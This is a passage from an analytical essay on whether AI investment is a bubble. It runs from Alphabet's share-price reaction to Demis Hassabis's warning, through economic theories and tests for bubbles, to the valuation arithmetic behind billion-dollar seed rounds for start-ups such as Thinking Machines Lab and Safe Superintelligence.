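The simplest assumption is that Alphabet would have moved exactly as much as the market. With the Nasdaq Composite as the market, the expected return is 0.43% and the abnormal return is 1.63 − 0.43 = 1.20 percentage points. Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so this is roughly $47bn of market value.

A slightly better version accounts for how much a share tends to swing relative to the market. Beta measures this. A share with a beta of 1.13, the figure Google's own finance page gave for Alphabet in April 2026, tends to move by 1.13% when the market moves by 1%. Such figures usually compare a share with the S&P 500, which rose 0.50%, so the expected return is 1.13 × 0.50 = 0.57%. The abnormal return falls to 1.06 points. A careful study would estimate beta from prices before the event, but a small change in beta would make little difference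 on a day when the market barely moved.

Alphabet therefore did about one percentage point better than expected on the first trading day after one of its best-known executives had warned of a bubble. This difference means little, because Alphabet's daily returns usually vary by about that much. Their standard deviation over the 24 trading days up to 23 January was about 1.1%, and the share price moved by more than Monday's 1.63% on four of those days.

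Researchers commonly take an abnormal return seriously only if it is about twice its usual variation. Alphabet's 1.20 points would meet that standard only if the usual variation in its abnormal returns were 0.6% or less. That would require market movements to explain about 70% of the variation in Alphabet's daily returns, which would be a lot for a single company.

Reuters' *Wall Street indexes close higher ahead of earnings, Fed meeting* (2026) attributed the day's gains to investors preparing for results from Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla later that week and for a decision on interest rates. Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose the most in the S&P 500. Choe's *S&P 500 wins back all losses from Greenland dip* (2026) described a market recovering from the previous week's fall, which followed American tariff threats over Greenland. Neither report mentioned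 Hassabis, and no major news outlet appears to have linked a move in share prices to his interview.

One writer linked Alphabet's share price to other remarks Hassabis made that month. In *Why Alphabet Rallied Today*, Duberstein (2026) suggested that a rise on 21 January might owe something to a Bloomberg interview the day before, in which Hassabis said that Google's models were back at the leading edge and that there was "a lot more headroom". Duberstein also mentioned easing tensions over Greenland and admitted that the rise probably couldn't "be pinned down to any particular comment". Alphabet rose 1.98% that day after falling 2.42% on 20 January, so a partial rebound explains the rise well enough without Hassabis's remarks.

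Even a large move on 26 January would have been hard to interpret. Monday's price reflected everything that had happened since Friday's close, including President Donald Trump's threat to put a 100% tariff on Canadian goods. Share prices should react to what investors didn't already know, and Hassabis had made much the same point in three interviews since November. His claims that parts of the market were in a bubble and that Google would be fine if it burst might also have pushed Alphabet's shares in opposite directions, and a single price can't separate those effects.

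Shares in companies that sell computing power to start-ups would be a better measure of the market's reaction to the warning, as these companies would lose customers if the start-ups' funding stopped. Nvidia fell 0.6% that Monday, about one percentage point worse than the Nasdaq, while CoreWeave rose 5.7%. But Nvidia announced its $2bn investment in CoreWeave the same day, which is a much more likely reason for both moves.

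The companies Hassabis was talking about had no share price that could react to his remarks in Davos. A start-up such as Thinking Machines Lab gets a new valuation only when it raises money or is sold, and until then its investors can keep the old valuation on their books.

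## What makes an investment boom a bubble

Start-ups have no daily share price, so anyone who says that investors are overpaying for them needs some other estimate of what they are worth. Economists agree that the starting point is an asset's fundamental value, but they disagree about why prices rise above it and whether anyone can tell in time.

### Fundamental value and the bubble term

An asset's fundamental value is the cash its owners can expect to receive, with later payments discounted because investors want a return for waiting and taking risks. If D₁ is the payment expected in one year, D₂ the payment in two years, and r the yearly return that investors require, then:

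fundamental value = D₁ ÷ (1 + r) + D₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + D₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

Suppose a share will pay $10 a year forever and investors require a 10% annual return. The first payment is worth $9.09 today, the second $8.26 and the tenth $3.86. All the payments together are worth $100.

Now suppose the share sells for $120. A buyer who wants 10% needs to have $132 after a year. The dividend provides $10, so the share price has to reach $122. Future dividends are still worth only $100, so the part of the price that they don't justify has to grow from $20 to $22, which is also 10%. Economists call this part a rational bubble:

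price = fundamental value + bubble

bubble next year = bubble today × (1 + r)

The bubble is rational in the sense that nobody has to be making a mistake, because each owner earns the required 10% by selling to the next. In the example, the bubble grows to $52 after ten years, about a third of the price, and to about $2,350 after fifty years, or 96%. *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) proves that the bubble's share of the price always rises towards 100%.

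A bubble that might burst has to grow faster while it lasts. If there is a 20% chance each year that the price falls back to $100, the part of the price above $100 must reach $27.50 after a year if the bubble survives, so that its expected value is $22 (80% of $27.50). A price can therefore rise quickly even when every buyer knows that it may collapse. Blanchard and Watson (1982), in *Bubbles, Rational Expectations and Financial Markets*, concluded that bubbles are consistent with rational behaviour in many markets.

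The theory is also restrictive. Hirano and Toda (2024) explain in *Rational Bubbles* that a rational bubble can't exist if the price settles at a fixed multiple of the dividend, which makes the theory hard to apply to ordinary shares. A rational bubble also can't form in an asset with a known end date. The last buyer would pay only for the remaining income, so the buyer before would also pay only for income, and so on back to today. AI chips wear out or become obsolete, so a rational bubble can't form in them, though it could form in the shares of a company that owns them.

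According to *On the Inception of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices* (1986), a rational bubble must also exist from a share's first day of trading. A bubble can't be negative, because an owner can always throw the share away. If the bubble is zero, its expected future value is also zero, and since it can't fall below zero, it can't rise above it either. A start-up's shares could therefore be in a rational bubble only if its earliest investors had already overpaid. Real booms often seem to begin midway through a company's life, which is one reason to look at psychology as well.

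### Enthusiasm and Fama's objection

The historian Charles Kindleberger described bubbles as a process in his 1978 book *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*. An innovation opens up new ways to make money, credit expands, and people buy in the hope of quick gains until borrowers get into difficulty. Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, admired Kindleberger's stories but noted that he made little use of research in psychology. In Shiller's account, news of rising prices makes investors enthusiastic, and the enthusiasm spreads from person to person along with stories that might justify the prices. People join in despite their doubts, partly because they envy others' gains. In *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), Shiller added that a bubble doesn't have to burst suddenly, and that the stock market booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all revived within a few years.

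Hassabis's talk of an overreaction is closer to Shiller's account than to a rational bubble. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) defines a bubble more narrowly, as a price that exceeds fundamental value because owners believe they can resell for even more.

Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller, set a much stricter test. His prize lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He does not count a later fall in price as evidence of a bubble unless people could have reliably predicted it.

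His objection is partly technical, because anyone who says that a price is too high is also assuming a required return. The $120 share looked overpriced at a required return of 10%, but at 8% its dividends would be worth $125 and the share would be cheap. A sceptic would have to show that 10% was the right figure, which is difficult even for a share with steady dividends.

Fama also complained that the media celebrate whoever happened to predict the last crash without checking their other predictions. He told a radio reporter he would be convinced if Shiller predicted the next ten bubbles (WNIN, 2013). Shiller thought he could probably do it if he lived long enough. Someone with a 50% chance of being right each time would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

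The definitions can classify the same deal differently. Suppose investors pay $5bn for a start-up whose expected earnings justify only $1bn. They sincerely overestimate its earnings, and they plan to keep their shares for the dividends.

| Definition | Is this a bubble? |
|---|---|
| Price above fundamental value | Yes |
| Price held up by hopes of resale (Brunnermeier) | No, because the investors don't plan to sell |
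| Enthusiasm spread by rising prices (Shiller) | Only if other people's gains drew them in |
| Predictable strong decline (Fama) | Only if someone could reliably have predicted the fall |

### What happened after sharp price rises

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested Fama's claim on American industries between 1926 and 2014. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they required a gain of at least 50% over five years, which left 40 run-ups. They counted a crash if the industry's shares fell at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

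Of the 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash, or 53%, compared with 14% for any industry over any two years. They then repeated the exercise in other countries, where 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash, compared with a usual rate of 24%. The risk was higher after steeper rises:

| Minimum rise in two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
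| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Fama was still right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years after the researchers first flagged them, but the other 19 gained 46%, so the average for all 40 was about zero. Prices in the industries that crashed typically rose another 30% first. Software shares, flagged in March 1999, gained 59% over the next 11 months before collapsing. The same method had flagged software in 1978 and 1992, and neither run-up ended in a crash.

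Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when companies were issuing many new shares, and when newer firms had risen the most. Sales growth didn't help predict crashes in the American data. This matters for AI because people often cite fast-growing revenue as proof that a boom is sound.

Eight of the 21 crashes come from two manias, four industries in 1928–29 and four in 1999–2000, so the sample is effectively smaller than 21. A crash also doesn't prove that the earlier price was irrational, because investors may have had good reasons for optimism and then received bad news. Still, the results make Fama's demand look too strict, because an investor can know that the risk of a crash has more than tripled without knowing whether or when one will come.

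### Testing for explosive prices

Another approach looks for the pattern that a rational bubble would leave in prices. Researchers estimate how strongly each price depends on the one before:

price today = constant + δ × previous price + random change

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to speed up, as share prices normally do. If δ is above 1, each increase tends to lead to a larger one, and the price is explosive. The bubble in the earlier example would be explosive, with a δ of 1.10 per year. Researchers using the most common version of the test, by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, repeat it over many overlapping periods to find when the explosive growth began and ended.

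In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) applied this version to the Nasdaq and the seven largest American technology companies. They found bubbles in the index and in every company except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, thought the usual test for bubbles raised too many false alarms because it assumes constant volatility. They allowed volatility to change and applied their version to daily prices for 12 companies. They found bubbles still under way in two chipmakers, TSMC and Micron, and in only one large technology company, Alphabet, where Hassabis works. They dated Alphabet's bubble from October 2025. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2026.

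That result is weaker evidence of speculation in Alphabet's shares than the word "bubble" suggests, because the test uses only prices and can't distinguish speculation from a run of good news. Sarkar and Wells themselves linked Alphabet's rise partly to the stronger performance of Google's cloud business. A collapse in this test means that explosive growth has stopped, and shareholders may have lost nothing. Sarkar and Wells dated the collapse of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but by their own figures Nvidia's share price was $147 that November, eight times its price in January 2023.

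Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, showed that the usual test for bubbles can badly mislead during a technological change. They simulated an economy with no bubble, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for some years and then faded. The test should have given a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it gave one in 93% when they used share prices and in all of them when they used prices relative to dividends.

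They then used productivity, patents and investment in information technology to estimate how much of the Nasdaq's level could be explained by technology, and tested the rest for explosive growth. They still found it in the dot-com boom, between December 1999 and March 2000. They found none in the index during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, though Tesla and Apple showed some signs of it.

The method's weak point is how it treats investment in information technology. If investors overpay for AI companies and those companies spend the money on data centres, the method counts the spending as a sound reason for high prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their result limits how much speculation there could be but does not rule it out. Their estimates also imply that the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the level that technology justified, which suggests the adjustment may be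 too generous.

### Why these tests barely reach start-ups

Hassabis's most specific claim is about start-ups, and the best methods for detecting bubbles can't be used on them. Sarkar and Wells had about a thousand daily prices for most of their companies, while a three-year-old start-up may have had three, each negotiated in private and attached to shares with different rights. No statistical test can find explosive growth in so few prices. *Bubbles for Fama* doesn't help much either, since it covers listed industries with at least ten companies.

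Pessimists also have less influence on start-up prices than on the prices of listed shares. An investor who thinks a listed share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. Short selling pushes the price down. Shares in a private company are hard to borrow, so someone who thinks a seed round is overpriced can only decline to take part. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, recall models from the 1970s in which optimists set the price when pessimists can't act on their views.

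The effect grows with the number of bidders. Suppose investors' estimates of a start-up's value are spread evenly between zero and $4bn, and the average of $2bn is correct. If the founders ask three investors, the highest estimate will be $3bn on average. If they ask nine, it will be $3.6bn. New investors can therefore raise prices even if nobody becomes more optimistic.

Experienced investors know that they tend to win a deal when they have overestimated the company's value, and they can bid less to compensate. Founders also sometimes accept a lower price from a firm with a better reputation. So the lack of short selling doesn't mean that seed rounds are overpriced. But if they are, little will correct the price until the company needs more money.

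### Hype, over-investment and fair bets

Some apparent signs of a bubble can occur without one. Suppose a start-up has a 5% chance of being worth $40bn in five years and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value then is $2bn, so investors who require a 15% annual return can pay about $1bn today. That price is fair even though they will probably lose everything. A price of $5bn would be fair only if the chance of success were about 25%.

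Nobody can measure that chance directly, and a single result doesn't reveal it, because investors can lose money on a reasonable bet or profit after overpaying. Only a large group of similar deals could show whether investors typically pay too much. Multibillion-dollar seed rounds are so new and rare that this evidence will take years to arrive.

Over-investment means building more than customers will pay for. If four companies each build enough data centres to serve 40% of the market, any one of the plans might be sensible on its own, but together they provide 160% of what customers need, and prices will fall. Shareholders then lose money, even if the technology works as promised and none of the companies was hoping to resell anything.

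Hype is exaggeration about what a technology can do. It often helps inflate prices, but people can exaggerate about a company whose shares are cheap, and investors can overpay for a product that everyone describes accurately. Evidence that AI works, such as a new drug or a mathematical proof, can rebut a claim of hype, but it doesn't show whether a particular start-up is worth $5bn.

### Whether a bubble can stay in one part of the market

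Hassabis's claim that only parts of the market are bubble-like makes sense because each asset has its own price and expected earnings. In the American boom of the late 1920s, utility shares soared while railway shares lagged. Wang and Chen divide AI into layers, including chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They conclude that bubble-like pricing is concentrated in some private AI companies and speculative data-centre projects, while the largest listed suppliers have real revenue. They base this on a review of existing evidence, and they propose but do not run statistical tests that might confirm it.

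A bubble in one layer of the AI industry can distort what looks like fundamental value in another, because companies in different layers pay each other. Suppose overfunded start-ups spend $1bn a year on computing and the supplier keeps half of that as profit. If investors value the supplier at 20 times its profits, those sales add $10bn to its market value. The supplier's revenue is real and a multiple of 20 may look normal, but the $10bn disappears if the start-ups can't raise more money.

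How much this matters depends on the size of the overpriced part. If ten start-ups each raised $2bn and spent it all on computing within a year, they would spend $20bn. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765bn for AI-related capital expenditure in 2026, so the start-ups' share would be less than 3%. The seed rounds Hassabis criticised are probably too small to bring down the large suppliers by themselves. Companies such as OpenAI, which raise and spend far more, could do much more damage.

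Losses can also spread through shared investors, because a fund that loses money on start-ups may sell other shares or stop backing new companies, including good ones. In the 21 crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, the American stock market returned 24 percentage points less than safe government debt over two years. This suggests that an investor who avoided only the overheated industry would often have lost money anyway. It doesn't prove that the industries dragged the market down, because a recession or a rise in interest rates could have hurt both.

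### Whether some bubbles are useful

Some writers think society gains from certain bubbles even though investors lose. The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that technological revolutions begin with an installation phase, in which excited investors pay for new infrastructure. A crash typically follows, and then a longer deployment phase in which the rest of the economy learns to use that infrastructure. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, argued that speculation can fund innovations whose returns are too uncertain for a careful investor to calculate. Bezos expressed a similar idea when he contrasted an "industrial bubble" with a banking bubble, which leaves little besides bad debts.

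Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is an often-cited example. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the network nearly tripled in length over about the same period. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq fell 78% from its March 2000 peak and took 15 years to recover. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time, and several went bankrupt, but the cheap capacity later helped companies that sent video over the internet.

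These cases show that a bubble can leave something valuable behind, but not that the bubble was worth its cost. Suppose investors spend $10bn on a cable network that goes bankrupt, and a new owner buys it for $1bn. The new owner can charge very little and still make a profit. If the network provides benefits worth $12bn, society gains $2bn, although the original investors lose $9bn. If the benefits are worth only $6bn, society loses $4bn, but customers still enjoy the low prices and may consider the network a success.

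The losses also fall on people who never chose the risk. Pension savers may own part of a venture fund without knowing it, and employees can lose their jobs and the value of their shares at the same time. Railways and the internet would presumably have spread without a mania, perhaps more slowly and with less duplication. Defenders of bubbles can reply that cautious investors might have waited decades, but neither claim can be tested. Their favourite examples, like Hassabis's historical parallels, are all technologies that succeeded.

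AI spending may leave less behind than railway spending did. Track and fibre can last for decades, while chips lose much of their value within years. The buildings and power connections around the chips last longer. Start-ups without a product spend their seed money mostly on salaries and computing, so a failed one would leave little equipment, though its researchers could take what they had learned to their next employer.

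## Billion-dollar seed rounds for companies without a product

Hassabis's most specific complaint was about multibillion-dollar seed rounds for start-ups that had no product or technology yet. Very few rounds had come close to that description by the end of January 2026, so each can be examined individually.

### The rounds up to January 2026

The table lists the seed rounds of six AI start-ups, most of which former OpenAI or Google researchers helped to found.

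| Company | Date | Money raised | Valuation after the round | What it had to show at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn, as reported | Ten employees and a plan for a couple of years of research before any product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2bn | $12bn | A well-known team but no product |
| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300m | Not announced | A plan to automate scientific discovery |
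| Unconventional AI | December 2025 | $475m | $4.5bn | A plan for energy-saving chips and a founder with two earlier companies |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Late 2025 | $35m | $750m | A plan to design chips with AI |
| Humans& | January 2026 | $480m | $4.48bn | About 20 staff, three months after its founding |

Ilya Sutskever co-founded SSI in June 2024, soon after leaving his job as OpenAI's chief scientist. The company declined to give a valuation for its first round, but Business Day (2024) cited people close to the deal for the $5bn figure. In April 2025 SSI raised another $2bn at a valuation of $32bn, still without a product, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation*. The existing shares were then worth $30bn, six times their value seven months earlier, so the seed investors' $1bn stake was worth $6bn on paper.

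Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The Financial Times put its valuation at $10bn six months after its founding, but most other reports say $12bn. According to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), $10bn was the value before the investment, and the new money brought it to the $12bn that the company confirmed in July. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, called the $2bn round the largest seed round ever.

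Thinking Machines had a product by the time Hassabis spoke in Davos. In October 2025 it released Tinker, an online service that developers use to adapt existing AI models to their needs. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025) described it as the company's first commercial offering. The company did not release its own model until July 2026, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported.

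Thinking Machines was also losing staff. On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of the startup's founding team. Murati named a new chief technology officer the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Within a day there were reports of at least two more departures, according to Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026). Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already left for Meta. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the January departures, though unclear product plans had frustrated some employees. Thinking Machines had reportedly been in talks to raise more money at a valuation of $50bn.

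Sources disagree on minor details of the smaller rounds. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Periodic Labs, named Andreessen Horowitz as the company's lead investor, while Bort (2025), in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*, named Felicis. Reuters' *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026) gave the $480m figure that Humans& announced on 20 January, but the company's lawyers at Goodwin (2026) later reported more than $500m at a valuation of about $4.5bn. Both accounts imply a pre-investment valuation of about $4bn, so the company may have let in a few more investors at the same price.

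Ricursive Intelligence is a poor example of a giant seed round. The $300m it raised in January 2026 was a Series A, as Garfinkle noted. Its seed round was $35m, according to the data company PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* (Riccio, 2026).

### How many rounds fit Hassabis's words

Hassabis described the excess differently in each interview. The table shows how many of the seed rounds above match each description. As before, "multibillion" means at least $2bn and "tens of billions" means at least $20bn.

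| Interview | What he described | Seed rounds that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Fork, November 2025 | Rounds of tens of billions | None |
| Google DeepMind podcast, December 2025 | Valuations of tens of billions | None, though SSI's second round fits |
| CNBC, January 2026 | Multibillion-dollar valuations | Four: SSI, Thinking Machines, Unconventional AI and Humans& |
| Financial Times, January 2026 | Multibillion-dollar rounds | One: Thinking Machines |

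Humans& announced its round a few days after CNBC released its interview with Hassabis, so he may have had only three of the four in mind when he spoke to CNBC. He referred to seed rounds in the plural in the Financial Times, but only one round of $2bn or more was called a seed round.

The NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association, considers round names increasingly meaningless. Two other young AI companies each raised $2bn in 2025, SSI in its second round and Reflection AI in its Series B. Project Prometheus, a start-up that Jeff Bezos runs with Vik Bajaj, raised $6.2bn in late 2025. PitchBook's *2025年第四季度人工智能风险投资趋势* classed that round as early-stage, not seed. If it was the company's first money from outside investors, it fits Hassabis's description better than anything in the table. On the loosest reading, he was talking about four rounds.

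### How rare very large seed rounds were

Most seed rounds in 2025 were still small. The median American angel or seed financing was $2.3m, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2026). Thinking Machines raised about 870 times that amount. Pipeline Road (2026), citing the data company Crunchbase, reported that three-quarters of seed deals were for $5m or less, down from 93% in 2018. The NVCA counted 5,049 American seed and pre-seed deals in 2025, of which only 14, or about one in 360, exceeded $100m.

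Institutional Investor (2025) reported Crunchbase's estimate that seed rounds of $100m or more raised $10bn worldwide in 2025, a fifth of it for Thinking Machines alone. AI companies raised slightly more than $15bn in seed funding, about 42% of the total. That implies a total of roughly $36bn, more than a quarter of which went to rounds of $100m or more.

The concentration increased in January. The 40% in the headline of Garfinkle's article is a share of the money raised in seed and Series A rounds, not of the number of rounds. In the United States the share was over half, according to a Crunchbase article that CryptoRank (2026) reposted. But these figures cover only a few weeks, and a handful of deals can change them a lot.

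The largest seed rounds also grew quickly over the decade to 2025. Garfinkle (2025) reports in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round* that the largest seed deal PitchBook recorded in 2015 was for $50m, a fortieth of what Thinking Machines raised ten years later. She also notes that some past giant seeds were famous failures, including Quibi, a video service that raised more than $1bn before its launch and closed within a year of launching. One failure is weak evidence about the odds, but it shows that a company can lose a very large first round quickly.

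Prices for less famous start-ups rose more slowly. Peter Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, published figures from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups. In the second quarter of 2025, 95% of the seed valuations it recorded were below $72.2m, compared with $56.5m a year earlier and $49.9m in 2021. The NVCA's median valuation before the investment was $16m, 78% above its 2021 peak. Thinking Machines' valuation was still more than 160 times Carta's $72.2m figure. If prices for the giant rounds fell, most founders would not necessarily be affected.

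### Why investors pay so much

Investors in these companies are mainly paying for people. Meta reportedly offered Tulloch a package worth $1.5bn over several years and approached more than a dozen of his colleagues, according to Contrary Research. If one researcher can attract an offer like that, $10bn for a whole team looks less strange.

But Meta would be paying for work, probably with conditions about staying, while an investor in a start-up gets shares in a company that its researchers can leave. Tulloch turned Meta down at first but later accepted. SSI also lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta, and Sutskever took over the role. In the message about Gross's departure (SSI, 2025), Sutskever mentioned rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI and said it would carry on alone. An interested buyer could let investors sell their shares if the research fails, as long as the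 researchers are still there.

AI research also needs a lot of computing power. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, 50,000 AI chips would cost about $876m a year, so $2bn would pay for a little over two years, before any salaries. Hinchliffe said Thinking Machines' round was so large because the company needed computing power and talent to compete with laboratories that had started years earlier.

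This need for cash can push up the valuation by itself. Walker points out that valuations often follow from how much a company raises and how large a stake it sells. Seed investors typically take a bit less than a fifth. If the founders need $2bn and won't sell more than a sixth of the company, the valuation has to be at least $12bn. Nobody has to estimate future earnings to reach that figure. This arithmetic explains the price but doesn't justify it, because investors could refuse to pay, and the company would then have to manage with less money.

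Venture capital funds also fear missing the rare company that could repay all their losses. Riccio followed start-ups that received early money from the 15 most successful venture firms and found that only about 4% reached a valuation of $1bn, compared with 0.5% of start-ups in general. PitchBook (2026) described an "era of consensus deals" in which funds with money to spend crowd into the same few companies and push up their prices.

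Some investors have another reason to take part, because they sell the chips or computing power that AI start-ups need. Nvidia invested in SSI, Thinking Machines, Periodic Labs and Humans&, all of which need AI chips. Suppose Nvidia puts $100m into a start-up, which spends it on Nvidia chips that cost $30m to make. If the start-up could not have bought the chips otherwise, Nvidia has given up $30m for shares with a headline value of $100m. It can therefore pay a price that would be too high for a pension fund. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Alphabet also invested in SSI and sold it computing power. The NVCA estimated that about 30% of AI venture capital in 2025 involved money circulating between large cloud companies and AI laboratories.

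Bezos, who had found it odd that investors would give billions to a team of six, personally invested in Periodic Labs and Humans&. He might see no contradiction, since he hadn't objected to giving a few hundred million dollars to 20 people. But his investments suggest that people can think a market is overheated and still want a share in the best companies.

### Why the headline valuation is too high

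If start-up investors have the right to be repaid before the founders, they can agree to a $12bn valuation without believing the company is worth that much. Thinking Machines hasn't published its terms, but this right is standard.

Suppose its seed investors hold this right and think the company is equally likely to sell for $1bn or $18bn. They would receive the whole $1bn from the smaller sale, or $3bn for their one-sixth share of the larger one. Ignoring the time they have to wait, they get $2bn on average, which is what they paid. But the company's average value is only $9.5bn, so the $12bn headline valuation is about 26% too high.

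Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used the legal filings of 135 American unicorns, private companies with a reported valuation above $1bn, to find the terms of each class of share and estimate its value. Reported valuations were on average 48% above estimated fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. By these estimates, almost half of the companies were worth less than $1bn. Some recent investors had especially strong rights, such as repayment before all other investors or a guaranteed return if the company listed on a stock exchange.

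If Thinking Machines' $12bn valuation were overstated by the study's average of 48%, the company would be worth about $8bn. That is only a rough guide, because most of the companies in the study were older and had several classes of preferred shares. Gornall and Strebulaev's result shows that the headline price applies to the best shares and that employees and founders hold less valuable equity, not that the investors overpaid.

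Stock market listings are a more direct check on private valuations. According to the NVCA, 67% of the unicorns that listed in 2025 did so below their last private valuation. Many may have set those valuations in the 2021 boom, when interest rates were lower, so the figure may reflect the fall in prices since then as well as the way private valuations are calculated, which inflates them.

### What a $12bn valuation requires

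An investor who puts $2bn into a company at a post-money valuation of $12bn owns 16.7% of it. Suppose that later rounds reduce this stake to 10%, and that the investor wants a return of 20% a year for five years. The stake must then be worth about $5bn, so the company must be worth about $50bn.

That $50bn is an average over success and failure. If the company is worth nothing when it fails, the chance of success multiplied by its value in success has to reach $50bn. A 10% chance of $500bn would be enough, and so would a 50% chance of $100bn. The same rule works for any company:

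required average value = post-money valuation × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ share of the stake kept

The table applies it to the other rounds with the same assumptions, so each investor keeps 60% of the original stake after dilution.

| Round | Post-money valuation | Average value needed after five years | Chance needed of reaching $100bn | Chance needed of reaching $500bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
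| Ricursive Intelligence, seed | $0.75bn | $3bn | 3% | 0.6% |
| Humans&, seed | $4.48bn | $19bn | 19% | 4% |
| Unconventional AI, seed | $4.5bn | $19bn | 19% | 4% |
| SSI, seed | $5bn | $21bn | 21% | 4% |
| Thinking Machines, seed | $12bn | $50bn | 50% | 10% |
| SSI, second round | $32bn | $133bn | Even certainty is not enough | 27% |

The rule doesn't depend on how much a company raises. A larger round at the same valuation buys a larger stake, so each dollar needs the same outcome. Size alone therefore doesn't make a $2bn seed round more overpriced than a $35m one. The problem is the valuation, and the hardest one to justify in the table is from SSI's second round, which wasn't a seed round.

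At 17 times revenue, the multiple that investors paid for Databricks, a company worth $100bn would need about $6bn in annual sales, and one worth $500bn would need about $29bn. Thinking Machines would have to reach those sales with Tinker and whatever products came after it.

Anthropic, founded in 2021, reached a valuation of $183bn in September 2025, and OpenAI reached $500bn a month later, about ten years after its founding. These were private valuations from the same boom, so anyone who uses them to justify the price of a seed round is relying on other prices that may also be too high.

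The right to be repaid first only modestly reduces how much a company must be worth to justify the investment. Suppose Thinking Machines has a 10% chance of success, and investors would recover half of their $2bn by selling the team if it failed. The value it would need to reach if it succeeded falls from about $500bn to about $410bn. Most of the return would still have to come from the company becoming as large as the leaders in the field.

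The required chances also depend heavily on the return investors want. At 10% a year instead of 20%, the $2bn has to grow to only $3.2bn, and Thinking Machines needs a 6% chance of reaching $500bn. At 30%, it needs a 15% chance. No one outside the company, and probably no one inside it, can estimate its chances precisely enough to distinguish 6% from 15%.

### Testing the argument

Hassabis didn't explain his reasoning in full, but he seems to think that these start-ups' prices can't last because nothing shows that companies without a product or technology will earn money.

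Hassabis's description was mostly accurate about products. None of the four companies with multibillion-dollar seed valuations had a product when it raised its seed round, though Thinking Machines had one, Tinker, by the time he spoke.

It is less clear that they lack technology. Ekin Dogus Cubuk of Periodic Labs had led materials research at Google DeepMind and worked on GNoME, a system that identified millions of new stable crystals, as Deng, a partner at Felicis, wrote when explaining the firm's investment. GNoME belongs to Google, but Cubuk still knows how to build such a system. According to *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025), Naveen Rao of Unconventional AI had founded two earlier companies, including Nervana, an AI chipmaker that Intel bought. Bornstein works for Andreessen Horowitz, one of Unconventional AI's lead investors, so he has reason to be enthusiastic, but the sale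 to Intel is a matter of record.

These careers are some evidence of future earnings. A team that has built a leading AI model is more likely to build another than a team that hasn't. They are much weaker evidence that customers will pay, because OpenAI and Google provided the computing power, the customers and most of the colleagues behind the earlier success. Sutskever's record attracted investors to SSI when it had no revenue, as Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* reported, but that record is in research, not in running a profitable company.

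The weakest step in the argument is from missing evidence to the conclusion that the price can't last. A start-up with no earnings but a 10% chance of being worth $500bn may be fairly priced at $12bn. SSI's valuation rose sixfold without a product, but this doesn't prove that the first price was right, since a bubble would also push the valuation up.

Hassabis's argument is stronger when applied to the companies as a group. To justify their multibillion-dollar seed valuations, the four companies would need an average combined value of about $108bn after five years. The NVCA put the combined value of all 49 American venture-backed companies that listed in 2025 at $105.2bn. The largest, CoreWeave, accounted for $17.1bn, less than the average value that Humans& alone would have to reach.

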